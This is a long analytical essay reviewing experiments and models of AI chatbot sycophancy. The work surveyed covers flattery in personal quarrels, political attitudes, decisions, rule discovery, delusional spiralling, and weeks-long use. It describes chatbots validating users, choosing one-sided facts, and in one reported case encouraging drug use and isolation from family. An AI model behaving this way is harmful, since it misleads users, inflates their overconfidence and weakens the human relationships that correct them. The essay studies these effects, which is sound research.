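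Knowing that the reply came from an AI didn't protect people either. In Study 2b, participants trusted the reply more and thought it was better when they believed a human had written it, but this belief made no significant difference to how they judged the quarrel.

This result weakens the objection that a chatbot's criticism can't change people because the chatbot has no regard for them that they could lose. If that were right, the gap between the effects of flattery and criticism should have shrunk when people believed a machine was speaking, but the experiment detected no such change. A weaker version of the objection is still possible, because the human in the experiment was an anonymous stranger with hardly more standing than the machine. A sister or an old friend might have moved people much further.

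People also preferred the flatterer. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, depending on the study, and in Studies 2a and 3 they trusted it 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with a similar question. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In Study 2b, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that seeming objective makes flattery more harmful, but being persuaded could also have made people see the adviser as objective, since people tend to think well of someone who has just persuaded them.

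Warmth affected only moral trust, roughly belief in the adviser's integrity, where it narrowed the gap between the flattering and the critical reply. Either the warm critic seemed kinder than the cold one, or the warm flatterer seemed less sincere than the cold one. If the first explanation is right, a developer could recover some of the trust lost through honesty by paying attention to manners, as Plutarch advised.

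### What the quarrel experiments leave open

The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant met either approval or disapproval, so the results show the difference between the two but not how people would have rated themselves without either. Suppose the participants in Study 3 would have rated themselves 5.0 without talking to anyone. Then flattery raised their ratings by only 0.2 of a point, and criticism lowered them by 0.8. If they would have started at 4.4, flattery raised their ratings by 0.8 and criticism lowered them by only 0.2. The published figures fit both cases, though the first would encourage anyone who hopes that chatbots can correct people as a friend does, and the second would be alarming.

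Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Fröding and Peterson would let a merely friendly AI keep quiet about a user's drinking, but a user who describes his evening and hears no objection may conclude that there is nothing to object to.

Nobody knows who was at fault in the Study 3 quarrels. The researchers steered people towards ambiguous quarrels with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing them, and heard only the participant's side. Some participants had presumably behaved well. For them, becoming more certain that they were right made their judgement more accurate, and they may not have owed any apology they wrote after the chatbot criticised them. The imagined quarrels in Studies 2a and 2b avoid this problem because the forum had reached a verdict, but it had blamed the writer in all four, so a chatbot that blamed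 everyone would have looked good in those studies.

All the participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, and they answered right after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The studies therefore don't show how people elsewhere would respond, or whether the effect lasts.

Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, offers little criticism of these experiments. Meng accepted that the randomised studies show that affirming replies make people less willing to make amends. The objection to the human baseline concerns a separate claim, that chatbots affirm people more than humans do. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, which could discourage people from using it.

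In a reply quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They added that people close to the user might behave differently, but that it is an open question whether the gap between humans and AI would then be larger or smaller.

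### Political opinions and self-ratings

A 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. It discussed gun control with three groups, affirming the view of people in one, questioning the view of people in another, and following no special instructions with the third. A control group got no relevant advice and talked with it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment switched to GPT-5 and to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

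*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control condition, the flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Flattery also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, but a few minutes' talk about gun control is unlikely to produce large ones in people who have heard the arguments for years. Flattery and disagreement had effects of about the same size in opposite directions, which is some reason to think that both had an effect in the quarrel experiments too.

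Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot can do when told to flatter, but they provide much less evidence that an ordinary one entrenches people's political views.

After talking with a flattering chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about other things. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally clever and kind to begin with, and talking about gun control would not have made anyone more intelligent. The flattered group therefore had no grounds for its extra confidence, although any one member with a high opinion of himself may really be clever.

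Random assignment can't show how long a rise in people's self-ratings lasts or whether they act on it. A rating given minutes after a pleasant conversation may partly reflect a good mood.

The disagreeing chatbots lowered people's certainty, but people saw them as highly biased and the flattering ones as unbiased. Both kinds had instructions to take a side, so people recognised the bias only in the ones that disagreed with them. This fits Plutarch's view that self-love makes each of us our own first flatterer, and so ready to accept another flatterer as an honest witness. Criticism from a chatbot can evidently shift people who think it unfair, at least for a few minutes, but it is less clear whether they would talk to that chatbot again.

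In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of flattery, supportive facts and validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the person's opinion, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, the flattering ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing ones did. Rathje and colleagues found no such difference among the chatbots that gave no facts. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

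A chatbot that only says "great point" may therefore do little harm to a person's opinions, but one that politely gives him six arguments for what he already believes does more. Plutarch's flatterer also gave reasons, such as the expenses that excused a broken promise. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' study seem one-sided in the same way, since they leave out the other person's point of view in a quarrel.

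### Thirty decisions

The experiment with the largest scope seems to contradict all this. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, most with real money at stake. Participants might divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate someone's tax bill, or decide how much of three dollars to give a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked for a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

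The ordinary version was sycophantic by the study's measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. It also agreed more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected such a chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

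Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher number chose numbers about one standard deviation above those of people who leaned lower. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. Yes-or-no choices can exaggerate such movement, and the estimate falls to 0.13 when the researchers replace the three yes-or-no choices with ratings of certainty. Even so, the gap narrowed, whereas most of the experts had predicted that it would widen.

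Moving towards people who disagree with you is an improvement only if the answer you move towards is better. On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so their increased confidence on those tasks was at least partly justified. People also became more confident on tasks that were a matter of preference, such as how much to give a stranger, but there we can't tell whether the added confidence was justified because there is no correct answer.

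The more flattering version was 59 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it was supportive, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive. How far apart people were stayed about the same as without any advice. Flattery therefore pushed people towards their original leaning enough to cancel the benefit of the information. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted this push better than agreement did, and flattering language predicted it least well. This is consistent with what Rathje and colleagues found about facts and validation.

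In Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, people know roughly how much a chatbot flatters and allow for it. Suppose two people are each deciding how much of $100 to invest. One favours $80 and the other $20, and a chatbot's unslanted advice to both would be $50. It shifts its advice by $10 towards whatever the user favours, so it recommends $60 to the first and $40 to the second. If both are used to this, the first subtracts $10, the second adds $10, and both correctly infer that the unslanted advice is $50. Their views then move closer together. If the company makes the chatbot more flattering, so that it shifts its advice by $25, it recommends $75 and $25. The two people still correct by only $10, so they infer $65 and $35 and converge less.

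The explanation fits another of their findings, that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than less frequent users. Frequent users may have a better idea of what to discount, but they may also differ in many other ways, since nobody assigned them to use AI.

Participants found the more flattering version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies did prefer flattery, but they were choosing between approval and disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions also scored no better than the model without instructions, so people seem to like about as much agreement as they already get.

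### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering chatbot with no chatbot. Where the two designs overlap, the results agree that the more agreeable chatbot left people closer to where they had started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than none, and it wasn't for the thirty decisions they studied.

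One could even read the quarrel experiments in their terms. If people expect a chatbot to take their side, they learn little from its approval, which should barely change their judgement of themselves, while its disapproval is a surprise and should change it a lot. Most of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found would then come from the critical chatbot, and the experiments would show more about the good that honest criticism can do than about the harm of flattery.

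I would not go that far on the evidence, and neither would a cautious defender of chatbots, because I would expect people who discount flattery to recognize it.

Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues described flattering chatbots as fair or unbiased. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, these chatbots pushed opinions beyond those of the control group, so people don't fully correct for the slant. They might still correct for some of it out of habit without being able to name it, as people do with a friend who praises every restaurant.

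The topic probably matters too. A chatbot has information about taxes that the user lacks, so even its slanted advice on a tax bill may contain the answer. But when someone asks about a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's account of it. It can point out that the sister may have been hurt, but it can't confirm that she was. The information that pulled people together in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is therefore scarcer in the conversations where a friend's correction is most useful.

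People also had little reason to defend their leanings in that experiment, because they had just formed them about problems they had never seen before, and changing one's mind about a savings account is not humiliating. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but their moral tasks were choices still to be made, such as whether to share money. None involved judging something people had already done to someone they knew. The researchers say that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved.

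The topic can't be the whole explanation, though. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule. The puzzle has a right answer and nobody's identity depends on it, yet Conlon and Schwardmann cite the result as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's habit of looking for confirmation.

The strength of the flattery also differed, and is hard to compare across the experiments. Cheng and colleagues matched their flattering chatbot to commercial models by how often it endorsed what people had done. Conlon and Schwardmann matched theirs by the share of supporting arguments, and found it slightly more sycophantic than most of 102 other models. Both can be right about what is typical, because the same commercial model might give two sides of a question about savings and only one side of a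 quarrel. In the thirty decisions, four in ten of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant, whereas a reply that simply clears the user of blame includes no opposing considerations.

The comparison condition is the best supported of these explanations, because it reconciles the results without assuming anything about how people think. The other two remain plausible and largely untested. A better experiment would use people's own quarrels, collect the other party's account too, and compare an ordinary chatbot, a frank one and no chatbot. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, working with Sinan Aral at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, are running a multi-stage study of how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, which should help at least with the question of strength.

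### Self-assessment, opinion and character

Only some of these results concern how people judge themselves. Study 3 shows that people judge their own part in a real quarrel more favourably after approval than after disapproval, and Rathje and colleagues show that flattery can raise people's ratings of their own traits. Studies 2a and 2b concern an imagined self. The shifts on gun control and immigration are changes of opinion, and so are most of the changes in the thirty decisions, apart from people's confidence that they had chosen well. A person's views on immigration can become more extreme without changing how honest they think they are.

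Lowering someone's opinion of themselves doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle criticises both the vain man, who thinks he deserves more than he does, and the man who thinks he deserves less, whose fault he considers more common and worse. A chatbot that lowered everyone's opinion of themselves would help the vain but harm people who already underrate themselves. To show that disagreement improves self-assessment, researchers would need an independent measure of what each person was really like, and would have to find that people's ratings of themselves moved towards it.

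None of the experiments measures character, even where they measure self-assessment well. Character in Aristotle's sense is settled, and it shows in what people choose when the choice means giving something up. The experiments recorded ratings, small choices and letters minutes after a conversation, and the researchers did not follow up with participants later. An apology in such a letter might come from remorse, from a wish to satisfy a critical chatbot, or from a guess about what the researchers wanted.

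Alcibiades would have done well in Study 3 if he had answered its questionnaire while Socrates was still shaming him. He would have given himself low marks and promised to make amends, but his character showed in what he did after he left.

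## Why agreement misleads even a careful reasoner

People in the experiments tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased. Someone who makes this mistake can become far too sure of himself, even if he reasons faultlessly afterwards and is neither vain nor eager for praise. Basic probability theory shows how far wrong he can go.

### What an agreement is worth

Bayes' rule tells us how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The rule is:

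new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose you have quarrelled with your brother and are 60% sure that you were right. You ask a frank friend, who agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 20% of the time when you are wrong. You can learn a lot from either answer. If she agrees, your odds of being right are multiplied by 90/20, or 4.5, which takes them from 1.5 to 6.75 and raises your confidence to about 87%. If she disagrees, your odds are multiplied by 10/80, and your confidence falls to about 16%.

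A flatterer agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 80% of the time when you are wrong. His agreement multiplies your odds of being right by 1.125, so it should raise your confidence from 60% to about 63%. If you mistake him for the frank friend, your confidence will rise to 87% instead, and after three agreements, each treated as independent evidence, it will be over 99%.

The mistake also makes people overconfident on average. Suppose many people are in your position and 60% of them are right. If they all consult frank friends, some gain confidence and others lose it, and their average confidence stays at 60%. If they all consult flatterers whom they take for frank friends, 86% of them hear agreement and their average confidence rises to 77%, though still only 60% are right.

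Suspicion helps, but it also makes you discount honest agreement. If you think you are equally likely to be talking to the flatterer or the frank friend, agreement should leave you 73% confident that you are right. That is too high if the speaker is the flatterer, and well below what the frank friend's agreement would justify. To do better, you would need to know how often your adviser agrees with people who are wrong. Longworth found a similar difficulty in the idea that we know ourselves through friends, since we must already be able to judge whether a friend is right about us.

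### Three agreements or one

If you tell a chatbot the same story three times, it will probably agree three times for the same reason. Treating those agreements as independent is a mistake, even with an honest adviser. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this error correlation neglect, in which people mistake agreement between linked sources for separate confirmation.

Consulting several chatbots only partly solves the problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how far to trust a unanimous panel on a yes-or-no question. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. If they always made the same mistakes, they would still be right only 70% of the time. Chatbots trained on similar text and similar human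 ratings probably fall somewhere in between, as do three friends who have all heard only your side.

Unanimous agreement can even be a reason for doubt. *Too good to be true* (2016) models witnesses who pick a suspect from a line-up. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt is highest when five witnesses all agree, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long run without dissent suggests that something other than guilt is producing the agreement.

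The same can happen in the quarrel. Suppose you think your adviser has a 10% chance of being an extreme flatterer who always agrees and a 90% chance of being the frank friend. You ask her about the matter repeatedly, and we assume for simplicity that a frank friend would judge it afresh each time. Your confidence should rise to about 91% after three agreements, then fall to 86% after ten, because even a frank friend would probably have disagreed at least once by then.

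### When a chatbot chooses the examples

A chatbot can also mislead by giving true examples. Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models a user who has several hypotheses about how something works and gives each a probability. She mentions one to the chatbot, and her chance of choosing each hypothesis equals the probability she gave it. The chatbot replies with an example typical of the one she mentioned. She mistakes the example for a random sample of the world and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule.

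If the examples really were a fair sample, she would eventually settle on the truth, provided that it was among her hypotheses. With the flattering chatbot, users make no progress on average. Let P(h) be her belief in a hypothesis h, and P(d) the chance she gives to seeing a particular example d. The chatbot picks its examples according to her own beliefs, so P(d) is also how often the example really turns up. Her average belief in h after the reply is therefore:

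sum over all d of P(d) × [P(d given h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)] = P(h)

The two P(d) terms cancel, the chances of the various examples given h add up to one, and she is back where she started.

Each user, however, becomes more certain. Suppose 100 users each give a 40% probability to the truth and 60% to a falsehood. After a long enough conversation, about 40 will be nearly certain of the truth and about 60 nearly certain of the falsehood. Their average belief in the truth is still 40%.

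Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Many people are tempted to guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". The sequence 8-10-12 appears to confirm that guess, while 2-8-14 rules it out.

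| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen by the ordinary chatbot, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Nearly all the ordinary chatbot's users failed to find the rule, yet they became slightly more confident. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, as it should when people don't know the answer.

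The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The ordinary chatbot did worse than contradicting sequences, but that difference only just reached significance, on a one-sided test. Discovery was much higher with random sequences, but 16% of that group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If most of those who left were stumped, the random group's discovery rate is somewhat inflated. Counting them all as failures would still give a rate of roughly 25%.

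A fifth group used a chatbot told to validate them enthusiastically, with no instructions about which sequences to show. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. So the choice of examples seems to do more harm than the praise, as in the experiments on political opinions and on the thirty decisions. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, in which case it may not have been flattering anyone.

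A chatbot asked about a quarrel can only reinterpret the facts the user gives it. A woman who suspects that her friend is avoiding her may mention an unanswered message and then a cancelled lunch, and the chatbot may explain how avoidance would account for each. Each explanation is plausible, and after five of them she may feel that she has five pieces of evidence, when she has only the two she supplied herself.

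### Delusional spiralling

Some people have come to believe outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. After some weeks of talking with a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had recorded almost 300.

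Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether flattery could do this to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user starts at 50% on some yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds, which go as follows:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
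3. In some proportion of rounds the chatbot flatters. It then makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. In the other rounds it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot has no aim of its own about vaccines. A spiral is "catastrophic" if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each claim multiplies or divides a trusting user's odds on that answer by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more claims for it than against it.

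Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never spiralled. The risk was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was flattering, and it reached 50% when all of them were. A conversation made up entirely of flattering replies contains no information about the world, and the user ends up certain of whichever side she stated first. Chatbots that invented claims at random also misled people, but less often than flattering ones did, because random errors don't follow the user's opinion and so don't compound.

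Making the chatbot truthful reduced the danger without removing it. A truthful flatterer can support a false opinion whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens in 64% of rounds. An impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact in only 40% of rounds. A user who checked every statement would find nothing false, because the chatbot deceives by leaving facts out.

### Whether knowing about flattery protects the user

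The simulations also included an informed user, who knew exactly how the chatbot flattered but not how often. She began with an open mind about the frequency and estimated it as the conversation went on. She was much safer than an uninformed user at every level of flattery, but her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattering. Above that range, she soon noticed the flattery and stopped believing the chatbot. Truthful flattery was harder for her to detect than invention, and it raised her risk at every level from 20% upwards.

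A careful reasoner can know that some of a companion's replies are flattery and still be misled, because knowing this isn't enough to identify which ones. If she ignored them all, she would learn nothing from the honest ones.

Her risk is small, though, by a general result in probability theory. If she starts at even odds, understands how the chatbot works and has the right expectations about how often it flatters, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the "ideal" reasoner who spirals up to half the time is otherwise ideal but wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter with so many users, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million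 people.

This also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation that people who expect flattery allow for it correctly on average, since a correction that is right on average can still fail badly for the few people who spiral.

Real users, unlike ideal ones, may still be misled after a warning. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, and carried on. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, but it made no significant difference to how right they thought they had been or whether they meant to make amends. Although the results can't exclude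 a small benefit, they give little support to laws that rely on labels.

### Motives, feelings and other people

The users in these models want only the truth, and they voice their doubts in proportion to how strong they are. A modelled user who is 60% sure he was right in a quarrel with his brother would argue his brother's side in four conversations out of ten. A real person would usually argue his own side every time, so a chatbot that agrees with him always pushes him the same way. If he does write "I think I did something wrong", the chatbot in these models would help to convince him of it, whereas actual chatbots often reassure such people that they did nothing wrong. The models therefore probably understate how far flattery pushes people towards approving of themselves.

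These models also leave out companies' motives and take the chatbot's tendency to flatter as given. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company could gain from flattery even if users did not reward agreement. They assume that the company wants its model to look reliable and that users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Errors that match a user's beliefs then tend to go unnoticed, so the company benefits if its model leans towards those beliefs. Advice about quarrels seems especially prone to this, since few people who are told they treated their sister well would ring her to check.

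An ideal reasoner also doesn't care whether the chatbot is kind. The banners in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and the researchers suggest that flattery may work through those feelings. If so, a user could know the correct odds and still not act on them. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user who loves flattery and has her own biases, and finds that her opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional. This is a more realistic picture of a user, but the model assumes a love of flattery and doesn't measure how strong it is in people.

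The largest omission in earlier models is the user's contact with other people. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) point this out in *Teacher Knows It Best* and simulate a network of people who influence each other while their chatbots flatter them. Without help the group stays deluded, but a few well-connected members who learn the truth can correct the rest. The model assumes that these "teachers" find the truth and ignore pressure to conform, so it shows how correction could spread but gives no reason to think that one's own friends know better.

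How much a friend's opinion changes your mind also depends on what you already believe. In the quarrel with your brother, a frank friend's disagreement would take you from 60% to 16%. If you had first heard three agreements from a flatterer and mistaken them for a friend's, the same disagreement would take you only from 99% to 94%, and you would probably conclude that your friend had misunderstood.

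## What weeks of use do to users' growth and to their human friendships

A frank friend can correct you only if you still ask her what she thinks. Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes, which is too short to show whether people who confide in a chatbot keep confiding in their friends, and far shorter than a character friendship takes to form. Researchers have recently followed chatbot users for weeks, and in one case for about a year. None of them measured character directly, but they did measure humility, loneliness, time spent with other people, and whom users turn to for advice.

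### What people want from friends

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four other studies before the choice experiment in which a majority preferred a sycophantic chatbot. In Study 1, 228 Americans described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be to them. Some rated support from a person close to them, and others from an AI. In Study 2, 391 people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o and rated how much of each kind of support it had given them.

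The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
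| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (advice and new perspectives) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

So flattery added most of what people look for in friends but didn't detectably improve the advice. Aristotle's flatterer succeeds in the same way, by making people feel valued. Study 2 only compared two chatbots, though, so it doesn't show that either gave as much support as a real friend would have.

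In Study 3, 592 people named someone they would normally consult about their situation, discussed it with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked with the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). The second effect is more worrying for anyone who relies on friends for correction, because a man who feels he has said all he needs to about missing his sister's wedding may never ring the friend who would tell him to apologise. But these were predictions, and the researchers didn't check whether participants later contacted the person they had named.

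### Three weeks of flattery

In Study 4, which did follow people over time, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics in which someone was considering or had done something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical agreement about them could do harm.

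People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than an AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from those close to them. The shift appeared early and lasted, and it seems to have come from feeling understood rather than more certain.

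Users felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they had no more information about a user in the third week than in the first. So the growing feeling didn't come from the knowledge of a person's character that Aristotle thought took a long time to acquire.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though its members spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group that gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41%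 of the effect on satisfaction.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers assigned people to chatbots and didn't control how they felt. Someone who was already unhappy with her friends that month would also have reported a smaller difference. The satisfaction result also came from an exploratory measure and compares one chatbot with another. The group without a chatbot answered questions only at the beginning and the end, so the comparison can't show whether flattery made people less satisfied with their friends or impartial advice made them more satisfied.

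Three weeks of flattery made no detectable difference to intellectual humility (roughly, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong) or to how people rated themselves against the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that a single flattering conversation raised these self-ratings, so the boost may fade, or it may be hard to detect when the comparison is a neutral chatbot that also listens patiently. Flattered people tended slightly more to rate themselves above the people in their own lives, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.08).

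This is milder than the experiments on quarrels might suggest. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that the criticism caused much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found between flattered and criticised people.

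### The chatbot that disagreed

The challenging chatbot in Study 4 is the closest to an honest companion in these trials. It had the same standing instructions as the neutral chatbot, plus a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

People who talked with the chatbot that challenged them felt less understood than the flattered group, found the conversations less helpful, and felt less good afterwards. They were also less inclined to act on its advice, even though the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred and showed less regard for other people. Three weeks of disagreement does not seem to have harmed them, however, since their general mood was no different from that of the flattered group.

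The challenged group came away less certain of their views. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenged group but not significantly more so than the neutral one, which again suggests that disagreement had more effect than flattery. Given the topics, the loss of certainty was probably healthy, since someone thinking of dropping an old friend over a single slight has good reason to hesitate.

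Ibrahim and colleagues' main results on humility, self-ratings and social satisfaction compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. The case for the challenging chatbot therefore rests on how people felt about their conversations and how certain they were, and neither shows that it helped anyone grow.

The chatbot was also a rather poor copy of an honest friend, because it had been told to look for flaws, whereas a friend agrees when you are right. It kept no memory between sessions, so it could not have pointed out that this was the third friend a user had thought of dropping in a fortnight. A chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and objected only when it had grounds to might have been easier to like and more useful, but nobody in these trials used one.

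### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A chatbot's warmth can be separated from its agreement with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how far a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship: how much it joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and took an interest in the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, with a strength they can adjust. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

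In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and gradually took to the cold ones. People stayed attached to the warm versions even as they enjoyed them less. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster among users of the warm versions, who also became keener on AI companionship in future.

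Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. The estimates are precise enough to exclude a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kirk and colleagues also assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British politics. After a month, the first group had very slightly worse emotional health than the second.

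Aristotle thought that a friendship of pleasure ends when the pleasure does, but Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They regard this pattern as a possible sign of dependency. The 23% figure is weak evidence of that, because the sizes of the four groups they report imply that about 28% of people would have shown the pattern if changes in wanting and liking had been unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. It implies one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 among people who also talked about their feelings, as users of companion apps generally do.

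The trial is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a less ingratiating companion. Developers train chatbots largely on people's reactions to short exchanges, where charm matters most, but people may come to appreciate a plainer companion with longer use. However, Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, not honesty, and a user might get used to a chatbot's dry manner but not to its criticism.

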